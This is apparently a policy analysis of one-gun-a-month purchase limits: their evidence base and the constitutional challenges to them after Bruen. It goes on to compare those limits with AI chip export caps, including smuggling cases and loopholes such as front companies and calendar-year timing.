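Even a successful limit might have too small an effect on homicide for researchers to detect. In Koper's Maryland data, the extra risk attached to multiple sales accounted for about 3 percent of crime guns. If a limit eliminated that extra risk and gun homicides fell in proportion, they would fall by about 3 percent. New York's homicides fell by 17 percent from 1993 to 1994, and researchers couldn't detect a 3 percent effect among changes that large. The lack of a measured effect on homicide is therefore only weak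 evidence that limits don't save lives.

### Why the effect is so hard to isolate

Fewer than ten states have ever adopted or repealed a purchase limit, and most have kept theirs for long periods. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains that studies of state gun laws typically have only about 50 places to compare, which makes it hard to separate real effects from chance. Homicides and mass shootings are also statistically rare, which makes this even harder.

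States also tend to change several gun laws at once, as Virginia did in 1993 and 2020 and Maryland did in 1996, which makes it hard to separate the effects of each law. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* had this problem with other laws, because states that introduced background checks and record-keeping rules often did so at about the same time. Its method also relied on changes within each state over time, but many states barely changed their laws during the period.

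One way around this is to count a state's gun laws without distinguishing between them. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* did this for 2010 to 2017 and found that states with more laws received crime guns from more states and supplied them to fewer. Evidence for Action, a research funding programme, describes a study in which each additional law was associated with a fall of 1.6 percentage points in the share of a state's traced guns that came from its own dealers. Both results fit Knight's account of guns flowing towards strict states. Neither helps a legislator choose between a purchase limit and licensing.

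Displacement also affects the states that researchers use for comparison. As with Weil and Knox's study, if traffickers replace guns from Virginia with guns from neighbouring comparison states, the limit looks more effective than it is. More distant comparison states would reduce this error, but they are less like Virginia in other ways.

For homicide, a comparison between states can instead underestimate the law's benefit. If Virginia's limit keeps guns out of New York, some of the lives it saves will be in New York. A study that used New York as the comparison for Virginia would subtract those lives from its estimate of the benefit.

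## Are purchase limits constitutional?

Federal appeals courts have struck down two purchase limits, the District of Columbia's in 2015 and California's one-gun limit in 2025. In November 2026 another appeals court revived a challenge to New York City's 90-day rule without deciding the challenge itself, and a suit against New Jersey's limit is before a trial judge. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a purchase limit. States must now defend the limits still in force with examples of old gun laws, but few old laws resemble a limit on how many guns an ordinary person may buy.

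### The District's limit and the older test

The Second Amendment protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that individuals hold this right and may keep a handgun at home for self-defence. Most lower courts then judged gun laws by a balancing test, usually intermediate scrutiny. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government had to show that a law served an important purpose, such as public safety, without restricting the right much more than necessary.

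The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia applied this test in *Heller v. District of Columbia* (2015). It held that letting residents register only one pistol every 30 days interfered with "an individual's undoubted constitutional right to keep arms (plural)." Judge Danielle Forrest (2025) quoted that line in *Nguyen v. Bonta*, the ruling against California. The District said its limit would reduce trafficking, but the court found no substantial evidence of that. Traffickers don't register the pistols they sell on the street, so the court doubted that limiting registration would reduce the number they bring into the city. Judge Henderson, who had upheld the border rifle reports two years earlier, dissented.

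Virginia and Maryland could have made a better case under the same test, because their limits apply at the shops where traffickers buy handguns. They could also have cited Weil and Knox's trace study.

### What Bruen changed

In New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen (2022), the Supreme Court rejected the balancing test. Under the Bruen test, a judge first asks whether the Second Amendment's text covers what the challenger wants to do. If it does, the Constitution presumptively protects that conduct, and the judge upholds the law only if the government shows that it fits the nation's historical tradition of gun regulation.

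The research on trafficking therefore matters very little in court. Even a perfect study showing that Virginia's limit had halved its exports of crime guns would not save the law without comparable historical laws. A state also doesn't lose just because researchers can't detect any benefit from its limit.

In United States v. Rahimi (2024), the Supreme Court said that judges should compare a modern gun law with older ones by looking at why and how each burdens the right to bear arms. The modern law doesn't need a "historical twin". But even a law with a good reason behind it can still fail if it restricts people more than the founding generation's laws did.

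The Second Amendment mentions keeping and bearing arms but not buying them. A state can therefore argue at the first step that a limit on buying leaves everyone free to keep and carry guns. If a court agrees, the state doesn't have to show that the limit fits the country's history of gun regulation.

### Does the right cover a second gun this month?

California made that argument in Nguyen. The plaintiffs were people who wanted to buy more than one gun a month, two gun retailers and their owners, and three gun-rights groups. Because they challenged the law itself rather than its use against a particular buyer, they had to show that it was invalid in every application. A trial judge ruled for them in 2024. On June 20, 2025, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and eight other western states, unanimously agreed.

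California argued that the amendment guarantees only one gun, and that each plaintiff already had at least one. Forrest pointed out that the amendment's word "Arms" is plural. The word also covers weapons other than guns, so California's reading would give a person a right to just one weapon of any kind.

California's better argument was that its limit didn't stop anyone from owning several guns, since a buyer could get another after 30 days. The state relied on McRorey v. Garland (2024), in which the Fifth Circuit upheld a federal law that lets dealers delay a sale for up to ten days to complete a background check. The court also said that the Second Amendment does not "on its face" protect buying guns.

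Forrest replied that Ninth Circuit precedent protects people from any "meaningful constraint" on acquiring guns, even one that falls short of a ban. Two earlier cases show what the court considers too minor to count:

- In Teixeira v. County of Alameda (2017), zoning rules made it nearly impossible to open a new gun shop in parts of the county. The county already had ten gun shops, and buyers could get guns about 600 feet from the proposed site.
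- In B&L Productions v. Newsom (2024), California banned gun sales on state property, but customers could buy the same guns down the street.

Both laws restricted where people could buy guns. The one-gun law restricted how many they could buy anywhere in the state, so Forrest considered it a much greater interference.

She distinguished the background-check law by writing that, in California's case, "delay itself is the purpose". This isn't quite right, because her own opinion explains that legislators used delay as a means of stopping straw purchases. But the two delays do differ. The government can use the ten days to find out whether the buyer may legally have a gun, and it learns nothing new about him from the 30-day wait.

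Forrest doubted that anyone would let the government limit people to one protest or one worship service a month. The comparison is imperfect, since someone who owns one gun can keep and carry it every day. But it led to a question that California's lawyer could not answer at the hearing: if the state may require 30 days between purchases, what stops it from requiring six months or a year? New York City already requires 90 days.

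### The old laws that California offered

California lost at the first step, so it needed historical support. It asked for the "nuanced approach" that Bruen allows when a law addresses an unprecedented social problem or a dramatic change in technology. The state argued that gunsmiths in the founding era made guns slowly by hand, and that even after the Civil War, distribution networks could not support the bulk purchases possible today. On this view, there were no purchase limits then because nobody needed them.

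Forrest answered that arms trafficking was an old problem. In 1619 Virginia made giving or selling guns to Native Americans punishable by hanging, and in the 1670s the colony admitted that people were still selling them "greate quantities" of arms and ammunition. Massachusetts had similar trouble in the 1640s. California had also weakened its position by arguing in another case that cheap, concealable guns became widely available between 1828 and 1854. Forrest concluded that modern trafficking might differ from earlier trafficking in degree but not in kind.

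That conclusion is open to dispute. Her colonial examples involved sales to people whom the law barred outright, so the sale itself was the crime. Bulk buying is harder to police because each purchase looks lawful at the shop. Legislators who had never seen someone buy 20 identical pistols had little reason to pass a law about it.

California also offered examples of old laws that it considered similar to its limit. The table shows the main ones and the panel's objections.

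| Historical laws | What they did | Why they didn't help California |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial bans on arming Native Americans, 1600s | Barred sales to a group that colonists considered dangerous | California's limit applies to nearly everyone |
| Connecticut, 1646 | Barred residents from selling guns outside the colony | Residents could get a licence to do so |
| Virginia, 1600s | Barred people from carrying more than one gun near Native towns or far from English plantations | It limited carrying in certain places, not buying |
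| Georgia, 1837, and Tennessee, 1838 | Banned sales of certain knives and pistols | Other guns remained on sale |
| Mississippi, 1878 | Barred sales of deadly weapons to drunk people | It applied only to people who were drunk |
| Florida, 1838, and South Carolina, 1893 | Taxed or licensed sellers of certain weapons | They fell on sellers and did not cap purchases |
| Georgia, 1866 | Let officials tax each gun or dog above three on plantations in three counties | Owners could have as many guns as they liked |
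| Illinois, 1881, and the District of Columbia, 1892 | Made dealers keep a register of weapon sales | A register doesn't burden the buyer |

California responded to the objection that its law covers nearly everyone. It argued that the burden on dealers was similar to that of a ban on selling to dangerous people, which also reduces the number of customers a dealer can serve. Forrest replied that the limit mainly affects buyers, most of whom are not dangerous.

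The colonial Virginia law came closest, because it combined a maximum number with a restriction on when it applied. But it seems to have lasted only a few years, and Virginia had opened up the arms trade by 1676, a century before independence. Forrest wrote that even if the law had been a good match, a single law would not establish a historical tradition.

She contrasted these restrictions with research showing that early Americans often bought pistols in pairs and carried as many as six on a belt. But each of those pistols fired a single shot, so the custom is weak evidence that a modern buyer needs two handguns at once.

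### What the ruling leaves open

California's attorney general did not ask the full court to rehear the case, according to the gun magazine *Gun Tests*. The ruling took effect on August 14, 2025, when the court issued its mandate, the order that ends an appeal. The plaintiffs announced it in the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF, PARTNERS SECURE HISTORIC VICTORY IN NINTH CIRCUIT* (2025).

*9th Circuit shoots down California's gun limit law*, a commentary in the Daily Journal, argued that the limit did little for public safety. Because California registers every gun sale, it said, a trafficker who bought three guns in June to sell to criminals in July would be "amazingly foolish". Registration probably deters some traffickers. But California already recorded handgun sales in 1996, and Wright and colleagues found that police soon recovered hundreds of the handguns sold that year from people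 other than the buyers.

Judge John Owens joined Forrest's opinion and wrote a short concurrence. He stressed that the ruling covers only the one-gun-a-month law and that history may support other ways of restricting bulk and straw purchases, though he didn't say which.

Another part of the ruling could help Virginia. Forrest rejected a comparison with licensing laws because California gave law-abiding citizens no way to buy more than one gun in 30 days. Virginia allows this through waivers and an exemption for permit holders. These exceptions may make its limit easier to defend, although they also make it easier to evade. Maryland's exceptions are narrower, and a Marylander who wants two pistols for self-defence may not qualify for any of them.

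California's new limit of three guns in 30 days is harder to judge. Buyers can now get a second and a third gun immediately, so the state can argue that the law respects the plural "Arms". But they must still wait for a fourth, for no reason specific to the buyer, and a court that follows Forrest's reasoning could strike this law down too.

A larger panel of the same court gave California some help in September 2026, when it upheld two Hawaii rules in Yukutake v. Lopez. The rules require handgun buyers to use a permit within 30 days and owners to bring certain newly acquired guns to a police station for inspection, according to Maui Now's *Ninth Circuit upholds Hawaiʻi firearm licensing requirements* (2026).

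In Bruen, the Supreme Court said its ruling cast no doubt on "shall-issue" licensing, which requires the authorities to license anyone who meets set conditions. The Hawaii majority treated the two rules as part of such a system and presumed them valid unless the challengers could show abuse. It found that the rules imposed only "modest, procedural burdens", according to Edwards (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Reverses Course, Upholds Hawaii's Bizarre Gun Purchasing Restrictions*. Kostas Moros of the Second Amendment Foundation objected that this reverses the burden of proof, which Bruen places on the government.

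States with permits or waivers can now argue that their limits are also modest conditions within a licensing system. That argument works better for Virginia than for California. The majority found that the Hawaii rules didn't materially prevent anyone from getting a gun. A purchase limit, however, is meant to stop a buyer's next purchase until the period ends.

The Ninth Circuit's rulings also bind the federal trial court hearing the suit against the one-handgun-a-month limits in Los Angeles and Inglewood. The cities' best defence may come from Teixeira, since a customer who has reached one city's limit can drive to a shop in the next city. But a city that made this argument would admit that traffickers can evade its limit just as easily.

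### New York City and New Jersey

New York City's 90-day rule has survived one challenge without a ruling on whether it is constitutional. In Knight v. City of New York, a gun dealer argued that he lost money because he couldn't sell to people who wanted another gun sooner. According to the legal blog Second Circuit Civil Rights (2026), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held on January 13, 2026, that he lacked standing, meaning a personal stake in the outcome of the case.

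A group of residents brought the stronger case, Mills v. New York City. They challenged the 90-day rule, a ban on carrying more than one handgun at a time, a limit of two handguns per carry licence, and application fees of more than $300, which Bloomberg Law's *Challenge to NYC's Gun Laws Reaches Circuit* (2025) lists among the issues on appeal. Judge John Koeltl dismissed the whole suit in September 2024, according to the court order on Justia (2024).

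At the appeal hearing in November 2025, Judge Michael Park summarised Koeltl's reasoning as "you can defend yourself with one gun" and didn't see how that followed Bruen, according to Bloomberg Law's *Second Circuit Questions Rejection of NYC Handgun Challenge* (2025).

A year later the Second Circuit revived most of the suit. The panel wrote that the city's rules "seek in every case to delay licensed individuals' acquisition of handguns" (quoted in Charles 2026, *The City That Loves Violating Gun Rights*). That satisfied the first step of the Bruen test. The panel left the challenge to the fees dismissed and sent the other claims back to the trial court, where the city must justify its rules with history.

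The Second Circuit has therefore joined the Ninth in rejecting the argument that a limit on buying doesn't affect the right to keep arms. The decision also matters for Connecticut, whose limit of three handguns in 30 days delays the fourth purchase in much the same way.

New York City says it needs the 90-day rule to deter straw purchases. To win, it will probably have to offer better historical examples than California did or persuade the court that bulk gun buying is a new problem. The second argument has some chance because in 2024 the Second Circuit took the "nuanced approach" to a ban on guns in zoos, which did not exist at the founding. But the city's wait is three times as long as the one the Ninth Circuit struck down.

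In Struck v. Davenport, the challenge to New Jersey's limit, both sides had asked for summary judgment by autumn 2026. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. New Jersey can cite its permit system and its exemptions, but none of the exemptions covers an ordinary buyer who wants two handguns for self-defence.

Nguyen doesn't bind judges in New Jersey, so the state could win with arguments that failed in California. The losing side could then appeal to the Third Circuit. If that court upheld the limit, it would disagree with the Ninth Circuit, and the Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve such disagreements.

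### The ban on interstate handgun sales

On September 18, 2026, in *Elite Precision Customs v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives*, the Fifth Circuit voted two to one to strike down the federal ban on selling handguns to residents of other states. Judge Jerry Smith (2026) held that the right to keep guns implies a right to buy them. The ruling doesn't concern purchase limits, but it may be the most important recent one for traffickers.

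The Fifth Circuit had already made that point in 2025, in Reese v. ATF. California had relied on an earlier Fifth Circuit ruling that seemed to reject it. That ruling is the best precedent for purchase limits, but it now carries much less weight in that court.

The trial judge had upheld the interstate ban in September 2025, partly because he considered the burden modest, since buyers can still have an out-of-state handgun sent to a dealer in their home state. In an excerpt published in Reason's *Restriction on Handgun Sales to Out-of-State Residents Violates Second Amendment* (2026), Smith answered that the dealer is free to refuse and that this route "invariably calls for the payment of a fee". He did not accept even a minor infringement. His approach is stricter than the Ninth Circuit's, which tolerates constraints that are not "meaningful", and a purchase limit would be hard to uphold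 under it.

The government cited 18 colonial and state laws from 1642 to 1821. According to *Gun Owners Win Another Second Amendment Victory in Fifth Circuit* (Edwards, 2026), Smith sorted them into three kinds. Some kept guns at home during wars and other emergencies. Others regulated trade with foreign powers, which at the time included Native American tribes and, in effect, the other colonies. The rest were early consumer protection laws, such as inspection requirements for arms and ammunition. He concluded that none was similar enough to a peacetime ban meant to keep handguns from criminals. Judge Catharina Haynes dissented and agreed with the trial judge.

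If the ruling stands, some traffickers will no longer need a straw buyer or false identification. A man from Chicago with a clean record could drive to Mississippi, show his Illinois driving licence and buy ten pistols from a dealer. Mississippi, which is in the Fifth Circuit with Louisiana and Texas, was a significant source of Chicago's guns before the Brady Act.

He would still have to pass a background check, and the dealer would have to send ATF a multiple-sale report listing his Illinois address. An analyst might find that report more interesting than one about a local straw buyer. Traffickers with criminal records would gain less, because they would still need someone else to buy for them at a shop.

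Private sales could become the larger problem. Smith's ruling also covers the provisions that stop unlicensed people from selling handguns to residents of other states. If private sales across state lines required no more checks or records than local ones, a courier could buy handguns through private advertisements in Mississippi and leave no record of the purchases.

If other courts adopted the ruling, buyers could evade their own state's limit by buying handguns in other states, but limits in the states that supply guns would become more useful. Virginia's limit applies to anyone who buys from a Virginia dealer, so a visitor from New York could buy only one handgun there in 30 days unless he was exempt. Congress could reduce evasion by allowing interstate handgun sales only when they comply with the laws of both states, as it already does for rifles.

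The Justice Department may not defend the interstate ban. President Trump ordered it not to appeal another ruling that loosened restrictions on so-called gangster weapons, according to sources cited in CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling*. In *Reese*, the Fifth Circuit rejected the federal ban on selling handguns to people under 21. In October 2026 the department told a court that it would not enforce that ban anywhere in the country (Edwards, 2026, *Trump DOJ Tells Court It Won't Enforce Under-21 Handgun Ban Anywhere*). If the department treated the interstate ban the same way, a ruling that binds courts in three states would change practice nationwide.

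### Are reporting duties at risk too?

The multiple-sale reporting requirement is easier to defend in court than purchase limits, because the customer takes both handguns home the same day. In Nguyen, Forrest wrote that laws requiring dealers to register and track sales "do not burden the purchaser". On that view, a challenge to the reporting requirement would fail at the first step.

The Fifth Circuit may see it differently. On November 19, 2026, it ruled in *United States v. Deare* (2026) on the appeal of Jeremiah Deare, who was serving 97 months for conspiring to deal in guns without a licence and making false statements in connection with dealers' records. He argued that the federal licensing and record-keeping rules were unconstitutional. The trial judge had held that the Second Amendment didn't apply because these rules affect only sellers. The appeals court disagreed because the amendment's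 text covers the sale of guns. It sent the case back for more proceedings without deciding whether the rules were valid.

Judge Andrew Oldham argued in a separate opinion that an owner's right to keep a gun includes a right to dispose of it. If courts accept that argument, a dealer could object to record-keeping rules even when they don't burden the customer. The dissenting judge thought the Second Amendment didn't cover sellers.

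If a court reached the second step, multiple-sale reports would have better historical support than purchase limits. Illinois and the District of Columbia required dealers to register pistol sales in the late 19th century. Gun-rights lawyers could reply that these laws came a century after the Second Amendment, and that a register in a shop is less intrusive than a report to a federal agency. The earlier lawsuit over the border rifle reports doesn't resolve these points, since it was mainly about ATF's powers under the statute.

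### What the Supreme Court could change

The justices have continued to strike down gun laws under Bruen. In June 2026, in Wolford v. Lopez, they rejected a Hawaii law that barred people from taking guns onto private property open to the public without the owner's express permission, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Hawaii Gun Restrictions*. That case was about carrying guns, so it doesn't settle how much a state may restrict buying them. Moros argues that it confirms the government bears the burden of justifying any law that affects conduct covered by the Second Amendment's text.

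In September the Court ordered New York to respond in Calce v. New York, a challenge to the state's ban on stun guns. The order shows that at least some justices are interested, but they may still decline the case, and Turley (2026), in *A Stunning Case in the Making*, warns against reading too much into the order. A ruling could matter for purchase limits if the justices considered whether a state may restrict one weapon because people can have others, since California relied on similar reasoning when it claimed that one gun is enough.

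The Hawaii permit case would be more relevant if the challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear it, because the justices could then decide whether "modest" burdens on buying a gun need any historical support. If they said no, states would have a reason to rewrite their limits as licensing rules with an easy waiver, as Virginia's already partly is. If they said yes, every limit would need historical support, and the Court would probably also have to decide whether laws from the 1860s count as much as those from the 1790s. Forrest left that question open because she found that California lost under either standard.

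## What do these laws suggest for limits on buying AI chips?

A yearly cap on how many AI chips each buyer can acquire would have one advantage over a one-handgun-a-month law, because training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of chips at once. A serious weakness would be that most chip buyers are companies, and setting up another company is easier than recruiting another person to buy handguns. The United States put such a cap in its export rules in January 2025 but dropped it before anyone had to comply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

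### Why the number of chips matters

AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, also called accelerators, are specialised for training and running AI models. To train a model, a developer feeds it large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers, called weights, that determine its answers. Training the most advanced models takes so much calculation that developers link tens of thousands of accelerators into a single cluster. A company with 50 accelerators can do useful work, but it can't train a leading model in a reasonable time.

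Bulk buying of handguns matters mainly as a sign of trafficking, and a fairly weak one, whereas the quantity of AI chips someone buys is itself part of the danger.

That reasoning underlies the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). US government experts had concluded that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support powerful cyberattacks. BIS therefore wanted large clusters built only where there was little risk of diversion or misuse.

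BIS also has an aim that more closely resembles stopping gun trafficking. Since 2022 it has tried to keep advanced accelerators from China's military and intelligence services, which it believes could use even small quantities. For that purpose, a large order is only a clue to possible diversion, as a multiple handgun sale is to possible trafficking.

### A yearly allowance for each buyer

The 2025 rule required a licence to export advanced accelerators to any country, with exceptions. Companies based in 18 places that BIS considered low-risk, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. BIS would normally refuse licences for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Buyers elsewhere could get a limited quantity each calendar year without a licence.

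The limit was 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) a year. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit was therefore equivalent to about 1,700 H100s a year.

A purchase under the allowance would have gone as follows:

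1. The buyer certified to the exporter that it had not used up its allowance with all sellers that year, and that the new order would not take it over the limit.
2. The exporter shipped the chips directly to the buyer. Sales through distributors didn't qualify.
3. The exporter sent the certificate to BIS within 30 days of the export. It also had to notify BIS of shipments that totalled more than 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.
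4. The buyer told BIS when it reached the limit.

A buyer who wanted more needed a licence or approval as a trusted data-centre company. The rule also capped those routes, but by the number of chips installed instead of the number bought each year.

| Limit | TPP | Roughly how many H100s | What BIS counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly allowance per buyer | 26.9 million | 1,700 | Chips shipped in a calendar year |
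| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 | Chips installed |
| Approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | Chips installed |
| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | Chips installed |

A country's cap could double if its government promised to protect the chips. The caps were part of the policy for deciding licence applications, so purchases within the yearly allowance apparently didn't count towards the caps.

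BIS set the limits for approved companies about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It expected that size to grow quickly, so the limits rose eightfold in two years.

Exporters were supposed to start complying with the AI Diffusion Framework on May 15, 2025. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that industry and American allies had protested the rule.

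### The rules in 2026

In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications to sell some accelerators to China case by case. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Applicants must show that the total TPP they export won't exceed half of the TPP shipped to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Unlike a one-handgun-a-month law, this cap limits the total supply to China but not the share that any one buyer gets. A comparable gun law would let Virginia's dealers sell New Yorkers up to half as many handguns as they sold to Virginians, even if one New Yorker bought them all.

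The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, formally rescinded the 2025 rule. The new rule requires a licence to export accelerators to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the sales are reported. Those reports are the closest current counterpart to multiple-sale reports, because they give the government a record without blocking the sale.

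Congress is considering a way to check on chips after the sale. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips, such as a location check or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal training, argues that audits should be random because a buyer who expects one can move the evidence. In November, negotiators were discussing the bill as part of the annual defence bill.

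### How smugglers get accelerators

In the best-documented smuggling case, which began in Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Over about eight months from October 2024, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

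In a related case, prosecutors allege that conspirators obtained Nvidia chips through "straw purchasers and intermediaries". The buyers allegedly said that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where no export licence was needed. According to the charges, workers at American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake company, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

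According to court documents described by The Wire China, Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit in January 2025 on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 chips, and they agreed to split the order into three transactions. At that price, about $23,000 a chip, $160 million would have bought about 7,000 chips.

A cap like the 2025 allowance would have done little to hinder an operation of that size. The eight months fell in two calendar years, so one company could have bought 3,400 chips without exceeding the cap, and three companies could have bought all 7,000. The allowance also applied only to exports, so a straw purchaser who told an American seller that the customer was American would not have needed it.

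Other cases involve different routes and disguises, though most of what follows is still only alleged:

- In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Reports on the case describe the front as a real-estate company.
- In March 2026 they accused three men of seeking chips from a California company to ship to China through Thailand, in the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.
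- The same month, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* described a scheme to send American-assembled servers to China. The defendants allegedly used false documents and dummy servers to mislead inspectors.
- The owner of a California technology company allegedly helped smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers, in Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

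In December 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of a Chinese executive who allegedly diverted Nvidia servers to China for the company Megaspeed, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At Hsu's price per chip, $12 billion would cover about 300 of the yearly allowances, so a company buying on that scale would have needed far more than two or three fronts to stay within the limit.

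### Chips differ more than pistols do

A purchase limit can count handguns one by one, because ten pistols can arm ten people whatever the model. Accelerators vary so much in power that a cap on their number would mean little. The 2025 rule dealt with this by counting TPP:

| Chip | TPP | Number within the yearly allowance |
|---|---|---|
| A chip just powerful enough for the rule's basic threshold | 4,800 | 5,604 |
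| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 1,700 |
| Nvidia B200, a later model | about 36,000 | 747 |

If BIS had instead allowed 1,700 chips of any kind, a buyer who chose B200s would have got more than twice the computing power of one who chose H100s. The cap would have loosened with each new generation of chips.

TPP is still an imperfect measure. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, which makes it better at running large models. Chips below the threshold mostly didn't count, much as Connecticut's handgun limit doesn't cover rifles. A fixed TPP limit also loosens over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

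### Fifty-nine years or fifty-nine companies

Suppose that a buyer wants 100,000 H100s, enough for a very large cluster, and may acquire only 1,700 a year. Alone, it would need 59 yearly allowances. It could save time by buying through front companies, which pretend to be independent customers:

| Companies buying | Chips per year | Calendar years needed for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 59 |
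| 10 | 17,000 | 6 |
| 20 | 34,000 | 3 |
| 30 | 51,000 | 2 |
| 59 | 100,300 | 1 |

A gun trafficker under a one-handgun-a-month law can also split his purchases among straw buyers, but paying them adds more to his costs, relative to the price of the goods, than front companies add to a chip buyer's. At Virginia's old prices, 23 recruits at $100 each would add between a half and two-thirds to the cost of 24 pistols. At Hsu's price, 100,000 accelerators would cost about $2.3 billion. Even if each front company cost $1 million to set up and make look real, 58 extra companies would add only 2.5 percent.

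Needing many accomplices, any of whom might talk, is also less of a deterrent to chip smugglers than to gun traffickers. The directors of front companies can live in countries that won't extradite them to the United States, whereas a straw buyer in Virginia has a local address and a lot to lose. Using 59 front companies would still leave a lot of evidence, because each one needs a director, a bank account and somewhere to receive the chips.

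The obvious remedy is to count everything one owner buys through all its companies. BIS's 2025 rule did this for approved data-centre operators from the low-risk countries, counting the computing power of the company together with its parents and subsidiaries. But for the yearly allowance, the rule defined the buyer as the entity that owned the chips. A literal reading of that definition gave every subsidiary its own allowance of 1,700.

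Rules on who may buy go further in examining ownership. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced accelerators wherever it operates, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). This covers an openly owned subsidiary in Singapore but misses a company whose real owner is hidden behind someone else, which is the corporate version of a straw purchase. The November rule requires exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, so detecting hidden owners depends largely on how thoroughly sellers check profitable customers.

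### Who keeps the count?

Unlike federal multiple-sale reporting, the 2025 allowance covered a buyer's purchases from all sellers together.

The weak point was that the limit relied on buyers to certify their earlier purchases truthfully. Suppose a company buys 1,700 H100s from one exporter in March, then orders another 1,700 from a different exporter in April and falsely certifies that it has bought nothing that year. The second exporter can't see the first one's sales. BIS can compare the two certificates, but the second may reach it up to 30 days after the chips have left. BIS might learn earlier from the notices of large shipments, depending on when exporters send them. In Virginia, by contrast, the police check for earlier purchases before the sale.

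BIS could have used authorisation numbers, as Connecticut does for handguns. An exporter would ask BIS for a number, and BIS would refuse once the buyer had reached its limit. This should be easier to run for accelerators than for handguns, because few customers order hundreds of accelerators and a company planning a data centre can wait a day for an answer.

Splitting an order, as Hsu and Lenovo did, would not help a buyer under a central count, but it might avoid a reporting threshold that applied to each shipment separately. The first of Hsu's three transactions was for 32 baseboards with eight chips each, or 256 chips, above the roughly 200 that would have required a notice to BIS. A smuggler who knew the threshold could avoid the notice by ordering 190 chips at a time.

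### The New Year problem

The allowance followed the calendar year, so a company could have bought 1,700 H100s on December 31 and another 1,700 on January 1. With that timing, 30 front companies could have acquired 102,000 chips in two days.

A rolling limit like Virginia's would prevent this by counting everything a buyer had received in the previous 365 days. It needs exact dates, which exporters already record. The choice makes little difference to a patient buyer, since both versions allow an average of 1,700 chips a year. It matters more for chips than for pistols because a year's quota of chips is already enough for a sizeable cluster, and getting two years' quotas at once would double its size.

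### A cap on purchases doesn't cap what people own

A Virginian who buys a handgun every month for ten years can lawfully own about 120. Similarly, a company that bought its full allowance of H100s for five years could have 8,500. A company that already had 100,000 when the rule began could keep them all.

BIS's caps on installed chips limited how many chips a company could accumulate, but smugglers could exploit them because chips that a company had lost, damaged, moved or resold no longer counted. A company at its cap could sell 10,000 chips to a smuggler, report them as failed and buy 10,000 more. Virginia asks for a police report before someone replaces a stolen handgun. A chip rule could similarly require the buyer to return a failed chip to its maker, or at least give its serial number, before replacing it.

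A yearly purchase limit would restrict that company no matter what it did with its old chips. A government that wants to stop people from both smuggling chips and building large clusters therefore has reason to count both purchases and holdings.

### Renting instead of buying

A cap on chip purchases alone would push buyers towards cloud companies, which rent out computing power. A developer in Beijing, for example, can use accelerators in Malaysia without owning any. Gun law has no real parallel to this gap, because people can't fire pistols over the internet.

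The November 2026 rule tries to close this gap for companies based in China and other embargoed countries. It applies when a data centre gives such companies access to more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres that share work count as one. The rule also covers a data centre that starts serving these customers after receiving the chips, even if the exporter answered honestly at the time of sale.

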